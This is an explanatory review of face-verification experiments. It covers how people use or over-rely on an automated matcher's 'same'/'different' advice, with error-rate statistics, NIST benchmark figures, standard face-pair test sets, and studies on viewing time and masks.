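# Face-Verification Experiments on How People Judge Automated Matching

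## The matching task, the machine and the person who checks it

In a face-verification experiment, a person looks at two photographs and decides whether they show the same individual, often after seeing what a face recognition system decided about the same pair. One trial usually takes a few seconds. The screen shows two unfamiliar faces, photographed on different days so that clothes and hairstyle are no guide. The question "Do these photographs show the same person, or two different people?" appears with them, and a line under it reads "Computer says: same". The participant clicks "same" or "different", and the next pair appears.

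In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had participants judge 168 pairs of faces, the first half without the computer's decision and the second half with it. A comparison group saw the word "offline" in place of the decision. In four of the five experiments, participants knew exactly how often the computer would be right, but not whether it was right about a given pair. The researchers told them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

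The task is a simplified version of a check made at borders, banks and shop counters, where someone compares a face with the photograph on a document. Software now does much of the comparing, and organisations commonly keep a person involved to catch its mistakes. Researchers have to measure whether that person does catch them. A missed error can let an impostor across a border or lead to a wrongful arrest. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these systems, includes two cases, in Michigan and New Jersey, in which police arrested the wrong man after a face search. The research is young. In 2022, Carragher and Hancock counted only two earlier studies of how a system's decision changes the way people match one face to another.

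### From two photographs to a decision

A matching system is software that compares two face images. It finds the face in each image and converts it to a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, which engineers call a template or an embedding. Current systems do this conversion with a deep neural network, a program trained on a very large number of example images. The software then compares the two lists and returns a similarity score.

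There are several ways to compare two lists. The system behind Carragher and Hancock's experiments, a research network from the University of Surrey, treats each list of 512 numbers as an arrow in 512 dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For lists *a* and *b* the score is (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is +1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system counts a score of 0.40 or above as a match.

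Different systems score matches on different scales. Grother reports four algorithms' results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 algorithm failed to match the photographs, even though its score of 0.562 was higher than the 2025 algorithm's. A raw score therefore means very little to anyone who does not know the threshold, including experiment participants who are shown one.

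The system makes a false match when it judges two different people to be the same person, and a false non-match when it judges two photos of one person to show different people. The false match rate is the share of mismatch pairs (two different people) that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of match pairs (one person, photographed twice) that score below it. The chance that a given "same" decision is wrong depends on both rates and on how many of the people being checked are impostors, so neither rate alone gives that chance.

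Changing the threshold can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Suppose, for example, that a system scores five match pairs at 0.81, 0.68, 0.57, 0.46 and 0.34, and five mismatch pairs at 0.43, 0.31, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04.

| Threshold | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because one pair of strangers (0.43) scores higher than one pair of photographs of the same person (0.34). As the threshold goes up, the false match rate falls towards 0 and the false non-match rate climbs towards 1 (NIST, 2019). A system that never declares a match makes no false matches, but it is useless because it also misses every true match. Reducing both error rates together requires a better system or better photographs.

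With good systems and decent photographs, the scores for match and mismatch pairs can barely overlap. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran 78 pairs from two standard face tests through a research network with the same threshold of 0.40. The mismatch pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.39 and the match pairs between 0.42 and 0.84, so the network made no errors. Researchers can't use error-free results to study how people respond to wrong answers, which is one reason they usually insert the errors themselves.

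The choice of threshold is a policy decision, which Grother's slides leave to the system's owner. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the face lock on its phones. Carragher and Hancock report that the European border agency Frontex requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches and reject fewer than 5% of true matches.

### One claim or a whole database

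All of this concerns face verification, or one-to-one matching, in which the system tests whether the traveller at the gate is the person they claim to be. Face search, or one-to-many matching, compares one image with a database and returns the most similar candidates. A detective who has a still from a shop camera but no name needs a face search.

When investigators search a database for a face, Grother explains, the system typically returns a fixed number of candidates, eight in his example, whatever their scores. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight are wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. Whether a false lead goes any further depends on the person who reads the list. Setting a score threshold helps, but larger databases produce more false matches. If a search repeated the one-to-one comparison across a database of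 12 million, a false match rate of one in a million would still put about a dozen strangers above the threshold.

### How often people get it wrong

Most of us can recognize a friend in a bad photograph, but this skill mostly doesn't extend to strangers. Grother lists people we know well among the few cases where a human may still do better than software, and rates software far ahead on people we don't know. Carragher and Hancock write that people have only moderate insight into how good they are at identifying faces. Experiments on identity checks use unfamiliar faces because those are what a border officer sees, and including celebrities or colleagues would test a different skill.

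Unaided accuracy is the share of decisions people get right without the machine. Carragher and Hancock give error rates of about 10 to 20% for high-quality images taken under favourable conditions, and above 30% for images that vary as much as they do in real use. A later paper by Hua and colleagues, who include Carragher and Hancock, puts the average at around 20 to 30% even under favourable conditions. The difference is more likely due to the tests each paper was describing than to any change in people. Error rates depend on the photographs as much as on the people judging them, so it is risky to apply a rate from one set of photographs to another. In Carragher and Hancock's first two experiments, participants working alone got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, where guessing would get half wrong.

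Accuracy also varies widely from person to person. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport issuance officers were, on average, no more accurate than untrained participants, but individual officers ranged from 57% correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 95%.

### How good the machines are in 2026

According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency tests algorithms that developers submit to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, which summarises the one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the test, so it has an interest in how the results look, but the best and median figures here cover the whole field. For each kind of photograph, NIST fixes the false match rate and reports how many true matches the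 algorithm misses.

| Photographs compared | False match rate held at | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
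| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the camera. Kiosk photographs are taken automatically, with no operator, and many show the face tilted down or partly out of the frame. On these photographs, the best algorithm misses about one true match in thirty. Accuracy also depends on the supplier, since the median algorithm misses nearly seventeen times as many true matches as the best one on border photographs. Some algorithms well below the top still perform strongly, however. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in another edition of the NIST results, which followed a January report, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

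NIST calculates the false match rates in the table by comparing each face with those of many other people of the same sex, most of whom look nothing like it. The rate must be higher for people who borrow a passport, because they pick one whose owner they resemble. It also varies between populations. Grother's slides of June 2026 show one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. The software almost inevitably matches identical twins to each other. Grother attributes the remaining misses to very poor images, long gaps in time, children and injuries.

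For the same reason, human and machine error rates should be compared on the same pairs, not by dividing a human rate of 25% by the machine's 0.14%. The fair comparison still favours the machine, since the Surrey network classified all 168 of Carragher and Hancock's pairs correctly, while their unaided participants got about three in four right.

### Where the person stands

One reason to keep a person involved is that even highly accurate systems make some errors that are obvious to a human observer, as Carragher and Hancock point out. Grother thinks people may do better than machines with twins and siblings if the images are good enough, and at ruling out a match, for instance by finding a small mark on one face that the other lacks. Someone also has to answer for the decision. But "a human in the loop" can refer to at least three different jobs.

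A person can decide with the machine's help. The system gives its decision or score as advice, and the person accepts or overturns it and is responsible for the outcome in every case. Most of the experiments put participants in this position.

In other places the machine decides and a person reviews its decisions. At an airport e-gate, a reader takes the stored photograph from the passport, a camera takes a new one, and the gate opens if the two score above the threshold. An officer watches the gates for errors. Carragher and Hancock suggest that their task may stand in for this kind of review. Perhaps it does, but it could matter that an officer can let a decision stand by doing nothing, while a participant has to click an answer for every pair.

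In another arrangement, the person handles only the cases the machine refers. When an e-gate finds no match, or cannot process a traveller, an officer takes over. This officer never sees the system's false matches, because those travellers have already walked through. Nearly all the travellers the officer does see are genuine. If 10,000 genuine travellers and ten impostors used a gate that only just met the Frontex limits, it would refer about 500 of the genuine travellers and, in all likelihood, all ten impostors. The officer would see fifty genuine travellers for each impostor, all with the same advice attached, and might reasonably learn to discount that advice.

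In any of these jobs the person can rely on the machine too much or too little. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means overruling correct advice. In the older literature on automation, going back to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley in 1997, these are called misuse and disuse. Carragher and Hancock found both in the same groups of participants, who often left the system's errors uncorrected and also overruled many of its correct decisions. A wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't prove over-reliance by itself, because someone who clicks "same" under a mistaken "Computer says: same" may have thought the two photographs showed one person and would have clicked it without the advice.

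## Deciding whether face matching suits the question

To separate over-reliance from ordinary mistakes, a researcher needs to know the right answer to every trial and how often people miss it without help, and needs enough trials for a difference to show. Face matching is an easy way to meet these needs, which probably explains most of its popularity. But it meets some of them less well than it seems to, and researchers can't use it to answer some questions about reliance at all.

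### What the task offers

In face matching, the correct answer comes from the record of who sat for each photograph, so nobody has to judge it. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, for instance, built a test from 2,290 photographs of 2,087 people who had consented to the research. Researchers can then classify every response without dispute, for example as following wrong advice or overruling correct advice. A clerical error in the records would cause some responses to be misclassified, but researchers can check for such errors.

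Volunteers need no training. Edakoth and colleagues gave participants instructions and an iPad, and most finished twelve pairs within ten minutes. Accuracy also changes little with practice over a single session. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the group that never saw advice got 74.9% of pairs right in the first half and 75.1% in the second. If accuracy improves when advice is introduced, practice is therefore unlikely to be the cause. However, staff who match faces for a living may behave differently from untrained volunteers.

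Face-matching trials are quick. Hua and colleagues cite several studies in which people took five to six seconds per pair without time pressure, and Carragher and Hancock's participants needed about 18 minutes for all 168 pairs, including instructions. But a realistic matching system is rarely wrong, so each participant gets only a few chances to follow bad advice. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment saw two wrong decisions out of 84, and Hua and colleagues' participants saw six out of 78. A precise estimate of over-reliance therefore needs many participants, however quickly each one works.

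People also make enough mistakes on at least some sets of photographs for advice to help or harm them. Hua and colleagues first ran their time-pressure experiment on a short version of a standard test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The results were in the direction they had predicted but were not statistically significant, even with a large sample. Unaided participants had done unexpectedly well, which left little room for the advice to improve their answers, so the researchers switched to harder photographs. A researcher can't assume that a new set of pairs will be hard enough without trying it on people first.

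Because ability varies so much, researchers can also ask who uses advice well. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a test taken by 184 people, from students to forensic face examiners. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen match pair as more alike than a randomly chosen mismatch pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The median was 0.815, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Among 53 people, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of −0.11 between unaided ability and improvement with advice. This is indistinguishable from zero, although a sample of that size can't rule out a modest link. The wide variation in ability also makes comparisons between groups noisy, so it helps to measure each person with and without advice.

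Real matching systems give a similarity score for every pair, which researchers have used in several ways. Carragher and Hancock used the scores to decide which pairs their simulated system would get wrong. Phillips and colleagues rescaled the scores to match the scale on which people rated their certainty, so that they could average the two.

Finally, people already do this work alongside machines. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*, describe a steep rise in AI decision aids for checking facial identity. Edakoth and colleagues note that many of the staff who review such decisions have no formal training in comparing faces, so untrained volunteers are a better stand-in for them than they may seem. However, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, most experiments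 make half the pairs mismatches, whereas very few real travellers carry someone else's passport.

### Where it falls short

Good software hardly ever fails on the standard tests, which is the main difficulty for anyone planning a study. When researchers insert errors themselves, participants correct mistakes that the real system did not make.

Getting around this problem takes a lot of photographs. Edakoth and colleagues ran almost nine million comparisons through four commercial algorithms and kept the highest-scoring mismatch pairs within each of three bands, from lenient thresholds to strict ones. Each of 801 reviewers then judged nine mismatch pairs and three match pairs from one algorithm, without seeing any advice. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the mismatch pairs in the lenient band (a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000). In the strict band (between 1 in 100,000 and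 1 in a million), they accepted 21%, so a stricter threshold lets through fewer false matches, but those are harder for people to catch.

These are genuine errors, so the objection doesn't rule out the task. But they are all false matches, because the algorithms accepted every match pair in the test, so the experiment can't show how people deal with a system that wrongly rejects someone. The reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the match pairs, if "not sure" counts as a failure. The researchers suspect that showing three mismatch pairs for every match pair may have pushed people towards answering "different". If so, reviewers facing a more usual mix would catch fewer false matches.

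Another objection is that untrained participants can seldom say what decided their answer and can't retrace their steps to find a mistake. This seems to follow from Edakoth and colleagues' explanation that people take in a face as a whole, while professional examiners learn to set that impression aside and compare one feature at a time. The problem is partly a lack of training, since beginners get more accurate when told to look at particular features. But most experiments record only a click and perhaps a confidence rating, not how the participant reached the answer. Participants can't check the machine's answer either, because nothing in the photographs shows them where a score like "similarity 0.43" comes from.

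Participants have only two photographs and the computer's answer. Researchers leave everything else out on purpose, because a name or a date of birth would give people another way to decide. The experiments therefore test how people use advice when they can't investigate. A border officer, by contrast, can question the traveller or look through the rest of the passport, and a detective can find out where the suspect was that day.

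The last difficulty is that the same pairs tend to be hard for both people and machines, as Carragher and Hancock found when they compared people's accuracy with the network's scores. If the machine's errors fall mainly on pairs that people also get wrong, even a conscientious person checking its decisions will catch few of those errors.

The overlap between people's errors and the network's is only partial, however. Phillips and colleagues took 73 people's ratings of 84 face pairs and combined each person's ratings with those of a face recognition network published in 2015. If the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the network's, they averaged the two sets of ratings. Otherwise they used the network's alone. The average AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.947 for the network alone. Even someone with an AUC of 0.855 could improve the result, which would be impossible if people and the network always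 made the same errors. The researchers chose 0.092 because it worked best on these same data, so a new sample would probably show a smaller gain. When they averaged every person's ratings with the network's regardless of ability, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the network alone.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants never saw the network's answers, so it shows what their judgement could add, but not whether that benefit would remain if they saw the line "Computer says: same". The network was also old. The newer Surrey network made no errors on the same test, so a human partner could not have improved on it. With a system that strong, whether people improve on the machine depends largely on which errors the experimenter chooses to insert.

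### Baggage, medical images and AI-written claims

In baggage screening and medical imaging, much as in face matching, a person looks at a picture, sees a machine's result and decides. Some findings hold across these tasks. Carragher and Hancock cite a simulated baggage screening task in which people also made poor use of an automated aid. Phillips and colleagues based their rule about combining judgements partly on a study of more than 20,000 diagnoses by 140 doctors, made from mammograms or images of skin lesions. Combining two doctors' opinions was more accurate than relying on the better doctor only when the two were about equally accurate.

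The main difference between face matching and baggage screening or radiology is search. A screener or radiologist has to find the knife or tumour before judging it, and a researcher can observe how thoroughly they look. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which participants under time pressure searched X-rays less when they had an automated aid, so their reliance showed in their behaviour as well as their answers. Participants comparing two faces side by side have much less to skip. However, real medical images require expert participants, who are scarce and expensive.

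Checking claims written by an AI system is a more revealing comparison, because the person can look things up. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The researchers also built an AI checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons from them and gives a verdict. A face matching system gives its score in one pass, but to get a confidence figure from this checker, they ran it 50 times on every sentence and measured how often the usable runs agreed.

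The 475 people who checked the sentences without the AI's help could search the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time, while the checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it got only 60.5% right, while a majority vote of the human raters got 71.3%. The researchers raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker.

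They then showed different parts of the checker's output to separate groups of about 70 people and compared their accuracy on those 280 hard sentences. People who saw the verdict with its reasoning did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. Only the search results and quotations, shown without a verdict, clearly raised accuracy. People who saw these got 73.3% right, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse on the sentences that the checker had misjudged. In a further round, 264 people used this evidence, and combining their majority votes with the checker's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

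Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of that last gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters reached 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped. Participants in face-matching experiments perform much more consistently, at least within a session.

Face matching also avoids two problems with asking participants to judge a checker's verdicts on sentences. If the three trained raters were wrong about a sentence and the checker was right, the analysis would count a participant who agreed with the checker as mistaken. A wrong verdict can also come with sound quotations, which makes it hard to tell what a participant was relying on. In face matching, the advice can be the single word "same", so participants have only that word to follow or reject.

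But the study's most useful finding has no counterpart in face matching. Jain and colleagues could remove the verdict and leave the evidence, whereas removing a face-matching system's decision leaves only a score, which conveys the same verdict.

| Task | Where the right answer comes from | What participants must learn | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | Record of who sat for each photograph | Almost nothing | The same two photographs |
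| Baggage screening | The experimenter, who places the item | What threats look like on an X-ray | The rest of the image |
| Medical images | Biopsy or the later course of the illness | A great deal, for real cases | The rest of the image and, in a clinic, the patient's history |
| AI-written claims | Majority of three trained raters, in Jain and colleagues' study | The rating rules, from a short tutorial | Anything on the web |

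### A test for the research question

Face matching suits a study in which a participant who doubts the advice ought to look again and decide. It can show whether a displayed decision shifts people's judgement, and *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) reports from earlier work that such decisions do influence operators. It can also show whether the shift grows when the pair is hard or time is short, and whether knowing the system's accuracy matters. Each of these questions compares the same kind of judgement under different advice or conditions. Face matching works well for such comparisons because the correct answers are known with certainty and the trials are quick.

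If participants should respond to doubt by seeking more information, the researcher needs another task. Face matching can't show whether people look for evidence, notice that a source is poor or know when they have enough to decide. It also shows little about whether they can tell when not to use the system. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives that ability as one of two reasons for keeping a person involved, but in a typical experiment the researcher has already decided that every pair is suitable for the system.

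Many practical questions contain both kinds. Suppose a police force wants to know whether its detectives trust face searches too much. A matching experiment could show whether the word "match" makes a detective more likely to judge that two photographs show the same man, but not whether the detective would then check the man's alibi. To find that out, the researchers would have to give detectives a case file that includes an alibi and see who follows it up.

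## Choosing face pairs and setting their difficulty

The face pairs should be hard enough that advice can help, but not so hard that people are guessing and have no judgement of their own to weigh against the machine's answer. Unaided accuracy of about 75% is a reasonable target. Several research groups have published sets of pairs along with people's scores on them, and most experiments start from one of these sets.

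### The standard tests

The most widely used set of face pairs is the Glasgow Face Matching Test (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010). The researchers photographed 304 volunteers and built 168 pairs, half of them mismatches. The two photographs in a pair come from different cameras, about 15 minutes apart, and show the face from the front with a neutral expression. The researchers removed the background and clothing and converted the images to greyscale. For each mismatch, they paired two faces that people in a pilot study had judged very similar. Even in these near-ideal conditions, 300 people averaged 89.9% correct, with individual scores from 62% to 100%. The researchers then made a short version from the 40 pairs that produced the most errors, and 194 new volunteers averaged 81.3% on it.

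That second figure is out of date. White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022), in *GFMT2*, note that recent studies often find averages just under 90% on the short version. They suspect that some participants have seen the pairs before, since many have appeared in research papers, and that people now know the task is hard and take more care. Comparing a new group with the 2010 scores can therefore make the group look better than it is. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* made this comparison in a study of super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability with faces.

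White and colleagues built the second version, GFMT2, from the same pool of volunteers, this time using colour photographs. One photograph in each pair is a standard portrait. In the other, the person has turned their head, is talking or making an expression, or stands two metres from the camera. To find lookalikes, the researchers had an algorithm pick the four most similar faces for each person and then asked people to rate those. The full set has 300 pairs. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 320 workers each judged 50 pairs and averaged 75.9% accuracy.

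The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a studio portrait with a student identity-card photograph. According to *EGEFACE*, the photographs were taken eight months apart on average, and the test keeps the hair and clothing that the Glasgow test removes. The Expertise in Facial Comparison Test supplied the 168 pairs in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. Its photographs were taken in uncontrolled settings on different days, and both people and the algorithms of the time often got the pairs wrong. The Stirling Famous Face Matching Task comes from Carragher and Hancock (2020), *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*. Despite its name, it includes 40 pairs of unfamiliar faces.

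| Test | Photographs | Pairs (match + mismatch) | Average unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, full | Front view, 15 minutes apart, grey | 84 + 84 | 89.9% |
| Glasgow, short | The hardest 40 of these | 20 + 20 | 81.3% in 2010, often just under 90% since |
| Glasgow 2, full | Colour, with changes of head angle, expression or distance | 150 + 150 | 75.9% |
| Expertise in Facial Comparison | Uncontrolled settings, different days | 84 + 84 | 74–78% |
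| Kent, short | Studio portrait and student card, months apart | 20 + 20 | 65.3% when combined with the Stirling pairs |
| Stirling, unfamiliar faces | Faces unknown to participants | 20 + 20 | 65.3% when combined with the Kent pairs |

The 65.3% comes from Hua and colleagues, whose participants saw each pair for at most ten seconds, so people with unlimited time would probably do better. The other averages also come from different people in different conditions, so small gaps between them mean little. There is better evidence for comparing the Glasgow and Kent tests, because the same 100 people took both in *Body Language Influences on Facial Identification at Passport Control* and were clearly more accurate on the Glasgow.

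Pairs within a test can also differ widely in difficulty, which an average score doesn't show. On the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, 99.0% of Carragher and Hancock's participants correctly judged that the easiest match pair showed the same person, but only 21.9% did so for the hardest, which is far worse than guessing. More effort is unlikely to help much with a pair like that, because the photographs make one person look like two.

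### Ways to make the task harder

Lengthening the time between photographs is the most natural way to make pairs harder to match, since a passport photograph may be years old and people age, change their hair, and gain or lose weight. The Kent test's eight-month gap is short by comparison. Its photographs also differ from the Glasgow test's in other ways, so researchers can't tell from its lower scores how much of the difficulty comes from time alone.

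Pose and distance are easier to isolate. In GFMT2, each portrait appears in three pairs, one each for a change in head angle, expression and camera distance. Accuracy was about the same for head angle and expression, and notably lower for distance. Moving the camera back alters the apparent shape of the face and reduces the number of pixels it covers, so the distance pairs combine two difficulties. They also resemble the comparison a detective makes between a security-camera still and a police photograph.

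Image quality varies within the tests too. *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces* reports that the Kent portraits are 283 by 332 pixels and the card photographs are 142 by 192, about a quarter as many pixels. A researcher can also blur or shrink one image so that the same two faces appear in an easy and a hard version.

Covering part of the face offers the same advantage. Glasses and sunglasses on one photograph reduce accuracy, according to research cited in *Face masks and fake masks*, and so do surgical masks. But a covering can also bias people toward one answer. In *Two face masks are better than one*, participants answered "different" more often when only one face wore a mask than when both or neither did. On match pairs, they did worse with one mask than with two. Anyone who masks one photograph to make the task harder should report match and mismatch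 pairs separately, because the mask affects them differently.

People tend to be worse at matching faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so the difficulty of a pair depends partly on the viewer's ethnicity. Most standard sets do little to help researchers account for this. The Kent pairs show Caucasian faces, and the Glasgow volunteers were mainly young and Caucasian. When researchers test a more varied group on these sets, differences in accuracy between participants will partly reflect the choice of photographs. Some algorithms also have racial biases, and Carragher and Hancock call for research on how people and systems perform together on faces of various ethnicities. Until someone does that research, results from the standard sets are a weak guide to performance at a border post where most travellers are of a different ethnicity from the officers.

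Finally, a researcher can limit how long people look at the faces. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier study in which accuracy rose from about 60% at 0.2 seconds to close to 90% at two seconds, with no further improvement when time was unlimited. Other studies they cite found that people were less accurate with two seconds than with eight, ten or thirty. The results may differ because some studies used easier pairs of photographs, which people can take in at a glance. Some of these studies removed the faces after a fixed time. Others set a deadline for answering, which puts a different pressure on participants because they can keep looking until the last moment.

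### Hard for people and hard for machines

A researcher can select harder pairs from a large pool instead of changing the photographs, using either past participants' accuracy or a matching system's scores. Burton and colleagues used people's errors to make the short Glasgow test. *The Oxford Face Matching Test* used algorithms to set its pairs' difficulty because it was meant both for ordinary people and for people with prosopagnosia, who have severe trouble recognizing faces. A set whose difficulty suits one group may suit the other badly, but algorithms' ratings at least don't depend on which group the researcher tested first.

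The two methods pick different pairs, however. Carragher and Hancock compared the Surrey network's scores with the unaided accuracy of 383 people. For match pairs, the correlation was 0.56, so people did better on pairs with high scores. For mismatch pairs it was −0.27, so people did slightly worse on strangers whom the network scored as similar. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 31% of the variation in human accuracy on match pairs and 7% on mismatch pairs. More than 90% of people correctly judged some pairs that scored close to the network's threshold, while fewer than half correctly judged some that scored far from it.

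Machine scores may predict human errors better at the extreme. In Edakoth and colleagues' test, reviewers mistook mismatch pairs for matches more often as the algorithms' scores rose. The weak correlation in Carragher and Hancock's data comes from 84 mismatch pairs, all of which the network classified correctly.

Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, selected pairs by how certain three current models were about them. The pairs came from four public collections, which vary the person's age, head angle, image quality or the presence of a mask. Sixty people then judged several thousand pairs without seeing the models' answers. Both people and models did better as the models' certainty rose. People were more accurate than the models only on pairs with certainty under 10%, where the models are easy to outperform because they do little better than guess. This result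 fits the partial overlap that Carragher and Hancock found. Knoche and Rigoll acknowledge that some participants may have recognised a few of the faces.

Researchers studying how people behave when they find a pair hard should select pairs by human accuracy, because selecting by machine scores would produce mismatch pairs that are barely harder than average. Machine scores are more useful for studying whether people can catch a system's mistakes, since they show where the system is likely to fail. Researchers also need to decide which pairs the machine gets wrong, which is a separate choice from how difficult the set is overall.

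### Two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues used viewing time to test whether people rely on advice more when the task is harder. Their first experiment, which used the short GFMT2, found no significant effect. They attributed this to a ceiling effect, meaning that unaided scores were already too high. The explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the results, so the first experiment is still weak evidence against a large effect. They preregistered both experiments and reported both.

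For the second experiment, the researchers combined the 40 pairs from the short Kent test with the 40 unfamiliar Stirling pairs, then removed the easiest match and the easiest mismatch. They divided the remaining 78 pairs into three sets of 26, each with 13 matches and 13 mismatches, and used past scores to make the sets equally hard. Every participant saw one set for two seconds per pair, another for five and the third for ten. The researchers rotated the sets so that each appeared equally often at each viewing time, which prevented differences between the sets from making one viewing time look harder.

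The 129 participants, recruited online in the United States, knew that the simulated system would be right 92.3% of the time. On each trial, two faces appeared and then disappeared. The participant answered "same" or "different" and rated their confidence as "guess", "probably" or "definitely". The system's decision then appeared beside that first answer, and the participant gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The unaided figures below are calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues report.

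| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

Advice helped at every viewing time, and significantly more at two seconds than at ten. The gain at five seconds didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Participants also changed their answers more often after a two-second look.

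When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44.4% of its starting level at two seconds, 45.3% at five and 31.1% at ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two wrong decisions at each time, so the experiment could easily have missed a greater willingness to accept errors after a short look.

This experiment has two further limits. Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered unaided accuracy by less than five points, so the experiment compared a hard task with a slightly harder one. The faces also disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants could not look again to check it. An officer with a long queue is also under pressure, but can still look at the traveller again. Hua and colleagues suggest a different test, in which participants have a fixed time for the whole session and decide how to divide it.

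### Faces behind masks

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, made the task harder by digitally drawing a mask over the lower part of one face. They used eight pairs from the short Glasgow test and added four from a second collection to bring the demographics of the faces closer to those of their participants. They picked both matches and mismatches that a commercial algorithm had given high similarity scores, so the mismatches were difficult but the matches were easy by the algorithm's measure.

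In the first study, 49 people judged the unmasked pairs without advice, 51 judged them with advice, and 50 judged the masked pairs with advice. The advice read "SAME PERSON" or "DIFFERENT PEOPLE" and was right exactly half the time. Each pair appeared with one label for some participants and the opposite label for others, so the researchers could see how the label affected judgements of the same faces. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from certain that the faces showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

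Accuracy was 77% without masks or advice, 79 to 81% with advice alone, and 63 to 70% with advice and masks. To measure the influence of the advice separately from accuracy, Barragan and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone tells match pairs from mismatch pairs, and the criterion (c) is their leaning towards one answer. If H is the share of match pairs that people call "same" and F is the share of mismatch pairs that they call "same", then

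d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A positive criterion means a leaning towards "different". For masked faces with the label "SAME PERSON", H was 0.59 and F was 0.33. The z values are 0.23 and −0.44, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a criterion of about 0.10.

| Faces | Advice | Match pairs called "same" | Mismatch pairs called "same" | Criterion |
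|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | "Different people" | 75% | 16% | 0.15 |
| No mask | "Same person" | 82% | 21% | −0.06 |
| One mask | "Different people" | 52% | 13% | 0.55 |
| One mask | "Same person" | 59% | 33% | 0.10 |

Changing the label moved the criterion by 0.21 without masks and by 0.45 with them, so masks more than doubled the influence of the advice. Most of the increase came from mismatch pairs. With a mask on one face, people accepted 13% of these pairs as the same person when the computer labelled them different and 33% when it labelled them the same. Accepting a mismatch is the more worrying error for a border agency. Participants who saw masked faces were less accurate than the others but just as confident.

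A second study, with 497 people, tested whether a warning would help. Of the two groups who saw masked faces with advice, one was told that the system was right 65% of the time and the other 95%, though it was still right only half the time. The label moved the criterion by 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group, compared with 0.45 in the earlier study. Barragan and colleagues conclude that people should know that the algorithm can be wrong. That is sensible advice, but it rests on a comparison between two separate studies. The second had no group that saw masks and advice without an accuracy figure, so some of the drop could come from other differences between the samples.

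### Why hard pairs leave more room for gain

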